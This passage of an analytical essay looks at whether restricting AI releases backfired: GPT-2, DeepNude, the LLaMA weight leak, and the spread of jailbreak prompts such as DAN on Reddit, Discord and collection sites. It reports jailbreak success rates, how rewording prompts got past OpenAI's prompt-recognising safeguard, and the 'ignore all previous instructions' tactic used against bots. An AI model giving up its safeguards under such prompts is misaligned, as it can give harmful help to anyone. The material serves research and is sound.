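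How much harm a delay prevents also depends on defences. Suppose that after six months of studying the model, researchers can build a defence that halves the harm. If the developer releases the model immediately, it causes 6 units of harm before the defence is ready and 9 afterwards, or 15 in total. If trusted researchers study the model during a six-month delay, the total is 9. If nobody outside the developer can study it until its release, the total is 12. The delay reduces harm in both cases, but half of the possible reduction depends on giving researchers access.

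*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) sets out the disagreement at the time without recommending a particular policy. Some researchers thought it was futile to restrict a technology that people badly wanted or could easily build, because it would be misused anyway. Others thought that slowing its spread could give society time to prepare. The paper describes an "access ratchet", meaning that once a technology has become easy to use, the change is generally impossible to reverse. On that view, delaying each step towards a convenient product is worthwhile even if the underlying science is already public.

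*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined whether the time gained by delaying a release could be put to use. OpenAI had borrowed the idea of "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker before the public. The maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user. Gokaslan used the same comparison to criticise OpenAI, since delays in computer security often last only about a month. But Shevlane and Dafoe point out that no one can patch people's tendency to believe fluent text or recognise a familiar voice. Publishing AI research is therefore less likely to help defenders than publishing a software flaw, and they tentatively conclude that it will favour attackers in a significant fraction of cases.

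They also say that publication matters most for people who can use a piece of research but cannot produce it themselves. In GPT-2's case this probably meant people who could run a downloaded model but could not afford to train one. A government's propaganda agency could have trained its own. The Brown students showed that an attacker with similar resources could get round the restriction, but not that most potential attackers had those resources.

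OpenAI used the months partly for research, giving four outside groups access to the full model to study disinformation, extremist uses, bias and detection. In work by the Cornell partners, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, though a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI reported that automated detectors were right only about 90% to 95% of the time, and thought a practical system might need 99.9% or more. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of genuine posts would flag 50,000 in every million, and even one that wrongly flags 0.1% would flag 1,000.

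Four groups were not many for a model that had caused so much concern. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral body choose who gets early access, partly so that researchers can publish unflattering results without fear of losing it. Six months was also a short time to study the model's effects on society. Substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months and sometimes years, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

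In its final report on the release that November, OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Its staff had monitored online forums and found some people discussing misuse, but these people showed little technical understanding and no sign of being able to carry out their plans. Public forums reveal little about what a well-funded propaganda operation is doing, so the absence of evidence is only moderately reassuring. Still, it suggests that the delay prevented little harm, whether because few people wanted to misuse the model or because writing the text by hand was easier.

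Staged release could never have kept models of this quality scarce for long. By 2024, much larger models were openly available, and a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 cost around $20 to train from scratch (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). OpenAI could hope to gain time and experience. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI said in August 2019 that both the staging and the research partnerships were worth repeating, though it was judging its own experiment and may not have been impartial.

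### Whether the publicity drew imitators

Critics of the staged release could reply that OpenAI had shortened its own delay by making GPT-2 famous. The best evidence for this comes from Leahy, who told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned the model into a myth and that forbidding something makes it more enticing to someone with a hacker's outlook. He had initially assumed that a powerful organisation was hoarding information. His motives look like a mixture of curiosity, reactance (the urge to resist a loss of freedom) and the appeal of becoming known for doing something difficult. Nobody outside OpenAI had ever had the full model, but AI researchers were so used to open publication that they may have felt they were losing a freedom anyway.

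Other people had more practical reasons. The Grover team and the Brown students wanted to study GPT-2 and built their own models when they couldn't get the access they needed. The Brown students also wanted researchers to have a public model to compare later ones with. Google's cloud division supplied the computing for Grover and both student projects, apparently because well-known models trained on its chips were good advertising. According to Gokaslan, the division asked the Brown team to release their model quietly because Leahy's had drawn too much attention. Google would have wanted to advertise its chips even if GPT-2 had not been restricted, although GPT-2's fame presumably made the advertising more valuable.

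Publicity also encouraged restraint, because companies with a reputation to protect could no longer publish a large language model without someone asking whether it was safe. The announcement probably increased the number of people trying to reproduce GPT-2 and reduced the share who published the result. One publisher can make a model available to everyone, so restraint by others could delay its spread but not prevent it.

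Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "attention hazard" for research that alerts people to a harmful possibility they had not considered. OpenAI found a mild case through its monitoring, and in its final report it attributed the talk of misuse on forums to the February press coverage. But a would-be propagandist who read about GPT-2 that month could download only the smallest version, so the publicity did not immediately lead to more use.

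### DeepNude

DeepNude's makers put it on sale on 23 June 2019 as a program that people could run on their own computers. The free version put a large watermark over the fake nude images it produced, while the $50 version added only a small stamp that was easy to crop out. On 26 June Samantha Cole described the app in Motherboard, a technology news site. Demand overwhelmed the makers' server, and they withdrew the app the following day. They wrote that too many people were likely to misuse it and that some copies would surely circulate.

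As the makers had predicted, people shared copies of the program, including versions without the watermark. Others reconstructed its code and posted it on GitHub, a website where programmers publish software. GitHub removed several of these versions in July, but told Motherboard that it investigated complaints and did not check uploads in advance, so anyone could post another copy and leave it up until somebody reported it. The makers' withdrawal did not last long either. Deeptrace, a company that tracks deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio and video made with AI), reported that they sold DeepNude to an anonymous buyer in July for $30,000.

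In 2020 the company, by then renamed Sensity, published *Automating Image Abuse*, a study of an automated account on the messaging service Telegram. The account appeared to use an open-source version of DeepNude. Users sent it a photograph and got back a fake nude. They didn't have to install anything, and the basic service was free. By the end of July 2020 Sensity had counted about 105,000 women whose fake images users had shared publicly, almost three times as many as three months earlier. The count leaves out images that users did not share publicly, and it doesn't show how many people used the software.

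DeepNude differed from GPT-2 mainly in what people had to do to get a copy. In June 2019, someone who wanted the full GPT-2 had to train it, whereas someone who wanted DeepNude only had to find a person who had the file. DeepNude was also a finished product. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this kind of software a "product hazard" because people with hardly any technical skill can use it to do harm.

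Sharing and profit explain the spread of DeepNude better than reactance does. The app had been on sale for only four days, so few people had grown used to having it, and the Telegram users probably wanted fake nudes more than they wanted to defy anyone. News of the app may have made many of the first customers curious, but that was before its makers withdrew it. The press also covered the withdrawal, and nobody has separated its effect from that of Cole's article.

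This makes it hard to call DeepNude an example of the Streisand effect, even though far more people could use its technology a year later. The operators of the Telegram account made the technology cheaper and easier to use than it had been in the original app, and the original makers might have done the same if they had stayed in business. Their withdrawal probably reduced use for a while, but the demand remained and others could meet it.

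## 2022 and 2023: leaked weights, from Stable Diffusion to LLaMA

By 2022 some developers were using gated releases, which gave a model's weights only to approved researchers. Other people who wanted the model could wait for someone with a copy to share it, instead of having to rebuild it as the Brown students had done with GPT-2.

In August 2022 Stability AI gave researchers the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, ahead of a planned public release. A copy appeared on 4chan, an anonymous forum, before that release. Anyone could download the model legally soon afterwards, so the leak can't have added much to its spread. In October somebody broke into the systems of NovelAI, which sold subscriptions to its own anime-style version of Stable Diffusion, and stole the model. Its weights, which NovelAI had never offered to outsiders, began to circulate.

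Google published a paper on DreamBooth, a technique that teaches an image model to imitate a particular subject or style, but withheld the code because people might use the resulting images to mislead viewers. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues report in *Democratising AI* (2023) that one person reproduced the technique for Stable Diffusion in 11 days and published the result. Withholding the code gained Google very little time because its paper described the technique and anyone could download a good image model. GPT-2's imitators, by contrast, had to train a model from scratch.

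In June 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher published GPT-4chan on Hugging Face. He had trained an open model, GPT-J, on millions of posts from one of 4chan's most hateful boards, then let the model post there without telling the board's users. Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads. Copies survived elsewhere, and because GPT-J and the collection of posts were both public, anyone with some skill could have recreated it. Kilcher's stunt had attracted press coverage before the removal, so the model's fame is poor evidence that banning it made it more popular.

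### A week behind the gate

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. The code for running the models was public, but Meta gave the weights only to people it approved. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta invited applications from academics, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories, said it would consider them case by case, and limited the licence to noncommercial research "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". According to a *New York Times* report carried by the NZ Herald, people gave Meta an email address and downloaded the files once the company had vetted them.

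About a week later, a 4chan user posted a torrent containing the weights. Most accounts date the post to Friday 3 March, although Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) puts it on Thursday evening. Somebody then proposed adding the torrent to Meta's GitHub page, next to the link to the application form, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth. Tech Newsday interpreted this as mocking the application process.

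Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer with access to the official version, compared it with the leaked files for The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and found that they matched. Meta would not discuss where the leak came from, but admitted that some people had tried to get round the approval process. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time a big technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

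The most detailed account of the following days comes from Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped distribute the model. He published a transcript of his interview with The Verge under the name shawwn. He believed Meta had sent a download link to an approved applicant, who leaked the files and accidentally included the link. Presser found the link still worked and told other people. Meta shut it off within two hours. He accepted this at first, but then changed his mind, and 90 minutes later he had put up a mirror. His announcement received more than 140,000 views, and he assumed thousands of people had downloaded the model.

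His account has elements of both reactance and community sharing. He already wanted to try the model before Meta closed the link, but the closure led him to set up a mirror. He called the idea enticing and the result gratifying. That one mirror was enough to restore everybody's access, though one person's recollection cannot show how common his reaction was.

### What the takedown requests removed

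On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies of the weights, and the site complied. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned users not to upload any more. Two weeks later a contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint about a page that linked to the model and about other users' copies of that page. The contractor wrote that it had looked at a representative number of the copies and believed that all or most of them infringed Meta's rights (Meta, 2023). GitHub removed the whole network of 403 pages.

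This is the only firm count of copies from the leak's first weeks, but the 403 pages were copies of a short program that downloaded LLaMA from a mirror, not copies of the weights. They could all have depended on a single copy of the model. Removing them probably stopped some casual users, but Meta's complaints to GitHub and Hugging Face could not shut down the torrent, which did not pass through either site. The authorities had the same difficulty with Kino.to, the German site that only linked to pirated films.

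### From the torrent to the laptop

Having the weights did not immediately make LLaMA useful to most people. The model could continue text but had not been trained specifically for conversation, and setting it up took some technical knowledge. Stella Biderman, who directed the research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own hardware that could run the largest version.

The hardware problem is file size. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so a 65-billion-parameter model takes up about 130 gigabytes and a 13-billion-parameter one about 26. Storing each parameter less precisely, in half a byte, cuts the smaller model to roughly 6.5 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. According to a news feature reposted by AI Scholar, the lower precision reduced the model's performance surprisingly little.

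On 10 March, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that could run LLaMA on a computer without a specialised graphics chip. In mid-March, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model that they had cheaply trained to follow instructions. Vicuna, another chatbot built on LLaMA, followed at the end of the month. By 19 April, people were also building on the derived models. *LLaVA* (Willison, 2023) describes a system that combined Vicuna with a vision model and could discuss images.

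The leak probably does not explain this whole sequence. *Big Tech Isn't Prepared for A.I.'s Next Chapter* (Schneier and Waldo, 2023) describes programmers modifying the model immediately after it leaked, in ways that nobody had anticipated. But Meta had meant to give university researchers access, so they could have made Alpaca without the leak. Meta's *The Llama Ecosystem* (2023) credits academic institutions with producing much improved versions within days. The leak probably mattered more to hobbyists, who had little chance of approval and the most use for software that ran on a home computer.

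*Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that Stanford's Alpaca team held back its model's weights while it discussed them with Meta. The team soon took its public demo offline because the chatbot made false statements and costs were rising. A 4chan user, Alfredo Ortega, turned LLaMA into a chatbot that other people prompted to produce hate speech. He had downloaded his copy legitimately, according to the same article. Meta's approval process limited who could get the model, but an approved user could run it without anyone monitoring its output.

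### The pull of the leak and the pull of quality

Comparing LLaMA with unrestricted models of the time is one way to test whether people wanted it because Meta had tried to keep it from them. People who simply wanted a language model of their own had plenty to choose from. BLOOM, which more than 1,000 volunteers had helped to develop, had 176 billion parameters and could write in 46 languages. EleutherAI had published GPT-NeoX-20B and was releasing Pythia, a family of smaller models meant for research. Meta itself had published most sizes of an earlier model, OPT.

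Download counts can't settle the comparison, because Hugging Face's figures omit torrents, which is largely how the leaked copies of LLaMA spread, and automated software tests inflated the figures for OPT. What people said and built is more informative. Presser, who had helped to found EleutherAI and followed the field closely, told The Verge that the largest public language model before LLaMA had 20 billion parameters. But BLOOM was almost nine times that size and had been public for months. If even he overlooked it, making a very large model freely available was not enough to interest hobbyists.

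Unlike these models, LLaMA gave them strong performance at a small size. The *LLaMA* paper reports that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests despite being more than ten times smaller, and that it could run on a single graphics chip. BLOOM would have needed about 352 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on a MacBook within weeks of its release.

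OPT is another comparison, because Meta restricted its largest version, with 175 billion parameters, in much the same way as LLaMA. Meta told Vice that it was sharing LLaMA as it had shared its earlier large models. If LLaMA was the first leak of its kind, researchers had had access to the largest OPT for most of a year without it becoming public. The approval process and the supposed appeal of a restricted model were similar, but OPT needed far more hardware to roughly match GPT-3. It also came out before ChatGPT's success made language models famous in late 2022, so quality and hardware may not explain the whole difference.

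Early users' reactions also suggest that the restriction was not the main attraction. According to Presser, the consensus on Twitter during the first few days was that LLaMA was terrible. He traced the poor results to the settings in Meta's code, changed them, and decided that the model was close to GPT-3. Users were ready to dismiss the restricted model when it seemed bad, and many became enthusiastic once it worked.

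Llama also later lost users despite its early fame. Lambert and Brand find that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead.

None of this rules out a smaller effect. People learned from news of the leak that LLaMA existed and that they could get it, which they could not have learned from Meta's announcement alone. In July, Meta (2023) reported more than 100,000 requests for access, some of which may have come from people who heard of the model through the leak. Still, people acting out of defiance seem unlikely to apply through the official form, and the number of requests suggests that a great many people wanted LLaMA for ordinary reasons.

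### Open release as a test of backfire

On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use, including versions trained for conversation. Microsoft, Amazon and Hugging Face all offered it. People who downloaded it from Meta had to accept a licence, which required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Fortune (2023) described this clause as a way to lock out rivals. Almost everyone else could get Llama 2 legally, easily and for free.

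If forbidding LLaMA had been what made it spread, interest should have weakened once Meta stopped forbidding it. The published counts show the reverse.

| Date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 403 | GitHub pages removed for linking to leaked weights |
| July 2023 | over 100,000 | Requests to Meta for access to the first LLaMA |
| September 2023 | over 30 million | Downloads of all Llama-based models from Hugging Face |
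| September 2023 | over 7,000 | Derived models on Hugging Face |
| August 2024 | almost 350 million | Downloads of Llama models from Hugging Face |
| August 2024 | over 60,000 | Derived models on Hugging Face |
| December 2024 | over 650 million | Downloads of Llama models and their derivatives |

The September 2023 figures come from Meta, which also reported more than 7,000 GitHub projects that used or mentioned Llama. Meta's next download count, in August 2024, was more than ten times the count from about a year earlier. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported the company's count of derived models that month. All of these numbers suited Meta's case for open release. The last figure, from Meta's *The future of AI* (2024), is larger than the 476 million downloads that Lambert and Brand counted up to March 2026, probably because Meta included models that others had derived from Llama.

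Of the 30 million downloads between February and September 2023, 10 million came in the last 30 days and the other 20 million were spread over about 185 days. This allows a rough comparison of the periods before and after Meta made its weights openly available.

20,000,000 ÷ 185 ≈ 108,000 a day

10,000,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 333,000 a day

Downloads were therefore running at about three times their earlier rate. Open release does not explain all of the increase, because Llama 2 was also a better model than its predecessor, software such as llama.cpp had made it easier to run, and interest in language models was already growing. The figure for the earlier period also includes Llama 2's first six weeks and excludes the torrents. If several million people had used the torrent, the leaked model might have spread as widely as the official one, but Presser's estimate was in the thousands.

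By September, Meta counted more than 3,500 corporate projects based on Llama 2 on Amazon's and Google's cloud services. A leak could give a company the weights but not a licence to sell anything built on them, and a large cloud provider would not have offered its customers a stolen model. Meta's first restriction therefore lasted about a week for hobbyists willing to use a torrent, and 144 days for companies that wanted to stay within the law.

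Testing whether the restriction backfired requires comparing what happened with a hypothetical open release in February 2023. Under an open release, hobbyists would have had the same files a week earlier and from a better source, and companies could have started five months sooner. For the restriction to have backfired, extra publicity from the leak would have had to outweigh these advantages, which seems unlikely for a model that Meta had announced publicly and more than 100,000 people asked for. The leak did make LLaMA spread much further than the approval process alone would have allowed, which shows that the restriction failed but not that it backfired.

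The restriction on LLaMA may have backfired indirectly, if the leak showed Meta how much useful work outsiders would do for free and so encouraged it to publish Llama 2. In that case, the failed restriction contributed to the much wider spread of later models. In its own accounts, Meta credits demand from researchers and its long record of publishing software, and does not mention the leak. In March, Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research despite the leak. Biderman had feared that the leak would damage trust and make companies less willing to share their models with academics. Meta instead shared its next model with almost everyone, although other companies may have become less willing to share theirs.

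### Many holders, many possible leakers

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta about the leak on 6 June (U.S. Senate, 2023). They said LLaMA had "regrettably, but predictably" become available to anyone within days. Seger and colleagues also called the leak predictable.

Suppose that *n* people hold a model's weights, and that each has the same small probability *p* of leaking them, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody leaks is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one leak is

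P(leak) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With invented values for *p*, this gives:

| People with the weights | Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking | Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

If 1,000 people have the weights and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them, a leak is more likely than not. Better vetting reduces the risk, but making each person ten times less likely to leak doesn't lower the total risk if the developer then admits ten times as many people. To keep the total risk below 5% with 1,000 holders, the average holder would need less than a 1 in 19,000 chance of leaking. Checking someone's email address and employer is unlikely to show that they are that reliable.

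Meta has said how many people asked for the first LLaMA, but does not appear to have said how many it approved. The senators asked for that number and the criteria for approval. Even that number would understate *n*, because an approved researcher might share the files with students and colleagues, or keep them on a poorly secured machine. Grover's largest model had stayed off the open internet despite very light vetting, but it probably had far fewer applicants and much less publicity.

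The formula also assumes that people decide independently, which is not quite right. Many requests for a copy on a forum may tempt several approved users at once, and a prosecution might frighten all of them. Presser thought Meta could trace the leaker by checking which applicant had received the link in the torrent. Traceable links might deter careful people, but they can't bring back the file, and the person who posted LLaMA either didn't notice the link or didn't care.

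The senators asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use LLaMA through an API, or inside a controlled system run by Meta. Under either arrangement, no outsider would have held the weights. Either would also have ruled out some of the research Meta wanted to encourage, since the senators accepted that closed systems make the same testing and collaborative development harder. A developer that wants thousands of outsiders to examine a model's weights has to accept a high risk that the weights will become public.

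### Weights that stayed with the developer

OpenAI did not take that risk with GPT-3 or the models behind ChatGPT. People could use them only through a website or an API, as The Decoder noted at the time of the LLaMA leak. Google also kept its newest models to itself. As of late 2026, none of the main closed GPT, Gemini or Claude models appears to have had its weights leaked publicly. The closest case is Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in 2024 through a customer with early access.

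This record fits the arithmetic. A company that keeps its weights in-house has fewer people who could leak them, and it can monitor their access and make large files hard to copy. NovelAI shows that this does not always work, since an intruder doesn't need approved access. Larger companies can presumably afford better security. The public record covers only thefts that somebody revealed. A hobbyist who obtains a famous model has good reason to post it, whereas a government that stole one would want to keep the theft secret, so the absence of torrents is only weak evidence against espionage.

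Keeping a model's weights secret did not stop the public from getting the same abilities. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and less than three years later people could download a much smaller model that did better on most of the same tests. Closed models also helped developers improve open ones. AI Scholar's news feature describes developers training small models on the answers of large ones, which requires the large model's output but not its weights. LLaVA's makers did this with GPT-4, using it to produce about 150,000 training examples. Willison noted that OpenAI's terms of service might restrict the use of that data, but a user who ignores the terms can share such a dataset as easily as any other file.

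## Since late 2022: how jailbreak prompts spread in online communities

OpenAI kept the weights of the models behind ChatGPT on its own servers, but anyone could send the chatbot messages after it launched on 30 November 2022. People soon posted screenshots on Twitter and Reddit of ChatGPT giving answers that OpenAI had trained it to withhold. Jailbreaking became a hobby with its own forums, websites and well-known contributors. Developers responded mainly by patching their models, while Reddit left its main jailbreak forum open until December 2025.

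### DAN and its variants

The most famous early jailbreak was DAN, short for "do anything now", which told ChatGPT to play a character free of OpenAI's rules. The earliest example that Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found for *Do Anything Now* dates from 8 January 2023 and comes from a section of Reddit where people share prompts. About a month later, variants appeared in other sections of Reddit and on Discord, a chat service whose groups people join through invitation links. The last new variant of the basic prompt in their data dates from 11 October, 276 days after the first. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's repeated patches may have put an end to the prompt.

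By then, people had other prompts to use. A second family, which combined several kinds of trick, appeared in February and lasted until mid-November. Its prompts averaged 934 tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model processes), compared with 426 for the basic DAN.

Some evidence supports the common account that Reddit users revised DAN each time OpenAI patched it. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) report in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* that the jailbreakers they interviewed that winter saw methods stop working from week to week. Shen and colleagues found that the average length of jailbreak prompts peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updates to ChatGPT. But monthly averages can't link a particular revision to a particular patch. The longer prompts also did not clearly work better, since the correlation between length and success was weak (0.156)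 and not statistically significant.

### Who posted, and where

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 in three sections of Reddit, six Discord groups, three websites and two existing datasets. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, relying mainly on labels that users had added. Three people then independently checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

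The jailbreaks came from at least 803 accounts, and 632 of these (79%) shared jailbreaks only once. If each of them shared a single prompt, they supplied about 45% of the collection. Another 28 accounts posted and refined jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each, or about 250 in total (18% of the collection). The most persistent account published 36 prompts in three Discord groups over 250 days and adapted them to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Banning all 28 accounts would have removed some of the most experienced people but left more than four-fifths of the prompts.

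The researchers also sorted the prompts into 131 "communities", meaning groups of similarly worded prompts, not groups of people. About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, the prompts in one of these small groups were shared by two accounts in two places over 42 days. The larger groups averaged 24 accounts, seven places and 208 days. Shen and colleagues think people kept sharing the prompts that worked and soon dropped the rest. This is plausible, but part of the difference in duration comes from how they measured it. They counted the days between the first and last posting in each group, and a group with few postings is less likely to span a long period. An old prompt could also stay on a page after people had stopped posting new versions. One highly effective prompt stayed online for more than 240 days.

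Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites that collect prompts supplied more than 75%. The largest was FlowGPT, which accounted for 405 of the 1,405 prompts over the whole period. Another, JailbreakChat, let users vote on whether a prompt worked. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), people could change their votes at any time, and the site listed the prompts with the highest net votes first. Visitors could therefore skip prompts that had stopped working without testing them or reading through a forum. Some users of collection sites packaged a jailbreak with a model, so visitors didn't need to copy the prompt. Shen and colleagues describe these packages as a kind of service, which the forums helped to advertise. They also cite research on underground services that jailbroke public models for malicious purposes.

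The measured size of the shift depends partly on which sites the researchers chose to follow. Their Reddit data stopped at the end of November, so the websites' share for December is too high. Still, many people seem to have moved to the collection sites for convenience, since Shen and colleagues do not mention any forum closure that forced them to move. If jailbreakers change platforms even without a ban, a study of a later ban can't attribute every departure to it.

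Most prompts started on Reddit or Discord, and took an average of 23 days to reach the websites. One family of prompts circulated on Discord for 109 days before it appeared on a website and 142 days before it appeared on Reddit. Members had asked one another not to post the prompts in public, to avoid detection. People sharing a leaked model have less reason for secrecy, since LLaMA's weights worked just as well after thousands of people had copied them. But developers are more likely to patch a jailbreak if it becomes popular. Someone who finds one can gain admiration by publishing it, or keep it working longer by telling only a few friends.

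These figures count postings, so they don't show how many people copied the prompts or what they did with them.

### What the patches achieved

To measure how well the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the 11 largest families. They combined each prompt with 390 questions on subjects OpenAI's policies restricted, and asked every question five times. An attempt succeeded if the model answered the question instead of refusing or merely describing the subject. They repeated the test on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT at the time.

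| Version of GPT-3.5 | Questions asked without a jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The success rate without a jailbreak is high because the model usually answered questions about topics such as political lobbying and financial advice. The March version answered 5% of questions about illegal activities when asked directly and 52% with an average jailbreak.

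The June update made hardly any difference, although some of the prompts had been public for months. The weekly fixes that Inie and colleagues' interviewees noticed must therefore have missed many prompts. After an abrupt change in November, the model answered four times as many of the questions when people asked them directly as when they used the average jailbreak prompt. It refused even to add one and one when the request followed one of the disabled prompts. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves.

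That safeguard did not block every jailbreak prompt. When the researchers reworded the prompts, the success rate of the best one rose from 48% to as much as 86%, and they usually needed fewer than ten attempts to beat the original prompt's success rate. Of the 129 prompts they tested from smaller families, three still worked more than 80% of the time, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT. OpenAI may have overlooked these three because they were obscure.

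All of these success rates are for models that developers replaced long ago. *PrompTrend* (2025), a study of jailbreaks from online communities, reports much lower rates of 2.8% for prompts from Discord, 2.1% for those from Reddit and 1.3% for those from GitHub. Prompts from Discord worked more often against Anthropic's Claude models (3.9%) than against OpenAI's (1.6%). The two studies used different prompts, questions and models, so the gap between 68.5% and 2.8% doesn't measure progress. Even at a low rate, someone who keeps trying may succeed. If each of 25 prompts had an independent 2.8% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.972²⁵, or about 51%. In practice, prompts are often similar and fail together, which would make the true chance lower.

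*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) challenges the idea of an arms race. The study found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking, and that the models' replies became less toxic. The paper concludes that users are limited to a certain level of complexity while defences improve, and that academic research may be the only source of truly novel, highly complex attacks.

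This seems to conflict with Shen and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks were 1.5 times as long as ordinary prompts and grew longer over the year. But prompts can get longer through repetition, and length had little effect on success. Users may have revised their prompts constantly without getting much better at writing them. The fall in toxicity is weaker evidence for better defences, since it could also result from less offensive requests, and a chatbot can give dangerous instructions in polite language.

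### Why people write and share jailbreaks

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023. They first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The group included professional security testers, researchers, an artist and an inventory manager at a cannabis farm. Many demonstrated their methods during the interview.

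Most interviewees jailbroke models in their own time because they enjoyed it. They wondered whether a model would do something and tried one variation after another to find out, sometimes for an hour or two longer than they had intended. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Several described games in which the aim was to get a forbidden answer, such as a recipe for methamphetamine or a plan for turning the world into paper clips. Players enjoyed the challenge of getting past the refusal and didn't necessarily have any use for the answer.

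Many also wanted to expose risks. One hoped to show that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have his models under control. Others had professional reasons, including a man who wanted to be hired to jailbreak models. Many mentioned the attention they received online, and about 100,000 people saw one person's tweet about a ChatGPT joke.

The people sharing jailbreaks formed a small, sociable group. One participant estimated that at most a dozen people were active on Twitter, and compared their exchanges to improvised comedy, in which each person builds on the last idea. Members were careful to credit each other's work. Professional testers used the group's public posts to build their own collections of methods. Only one interviewee recalled any criticism for publishing jailbreaks, from someone who complained that the publicity was turning jailbreaking into a craze.

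Inie and colleagues do not list protest among the motives. Their interviewees did complain about bland, evasive answers, and the researchers labeled some interview passages "censorship" or "unwanted safety". But they put both labels in a leftover category, outside their main account of people's motives. The interviewees' metaphors sound more defiant, since they talked about getting past guards and over walls, but people can enjoy that challenge without feeling that the model's developer has wronged them.

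The interviewees therefore mostly described writing jailbreaks out of curiosity and for fun, and they published them partly because they wanted attention and enjoyed working together. The evidence for reactance is thin, perhaps partly because the interviews took place when people had only just started using ChatGPT and had not had time to get used to many freedoms. Reactance should be stronger after a patch, when the model refuses something it did the day before. Researchers could test this by comparing the number of new jailbreak attempts after a patch with the number after the launch of an equally strict new model, but no such comparison seems to exist.

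Ordinary users seem to have similar motives, but some also want specific information. In the survey for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 129 people said they had jailbroken a chatbot to explore its abilities and limits, 121 for entertainment and 120 to get specific information. The percentages (14.2%, 13.4% and 13.2%) imply a base of about 900 chatbot users, of whom at least 228 had tried jailbreaking. Many must have had more than one motive. Those looking for information wanted an answer the chatbot had refused to give, which doesn't require defiance or curiosity about the safeguards.

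Some people use jailbreak techniques against other people's chatbots. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes social media users who reply to a suspected automated account with a prompt meant to override its instructions. If the account obeys, they have exposed it as automated. A widely circulated but unverified screenshot appeared to show this happening to an account that was spreading falsehoods about the war in Ukraine. People who share this method may see it as a defence against propaganda.

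Interviews and surveys can't establish how much any of these motives contributes to the spread of jailbreaks. Inie and colleagues aimed to build a theory rather than test one, and mostly avoided reporting how many people held each view. They recruited people who posted in public, so they were bound to find many who liked sharing and few who kept their methods secret. All their interviewees denied wanting to do harm, but the researchers acknowledge that criminals would have been unlikely to admit it. People can also be wrong about their own motives. Above all, everyone in the study faced much the same restrictions, so there was no comparison group with looser safeguards.

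People can also write jailbreaks themselves. In *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 92 people with varied expertise tried to do so. According to Inie and colleagues' summary, people with no special training in computing or language models succeeded, although those who claimed more knowledge of jailbreaking tended to do better. Even a complete ban on sharing prompts would not stop people from experimenting on their own.

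### Reddit closes its jailbreak forum

In Shen and colleagues' data, the forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak supplied 225 prompts, more than any other section of Reddit. It had about 13,500 members in late 2023 and more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it on 18 December 2025. Membership grew about seventeenfold while developers were patching their models, but ChatGPT also gained many users in those two years, and people often remain members of a forum after losing interest.

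In its notice, Reddit said only that the forum had broken Rule 8. PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, reported that this rule usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit and that the forum had received no warning. Some users guessed that Reddit was worried that prompts would disrupt its agreements to supply data to AI companies, but Reddit does not appear to have confirmed this.

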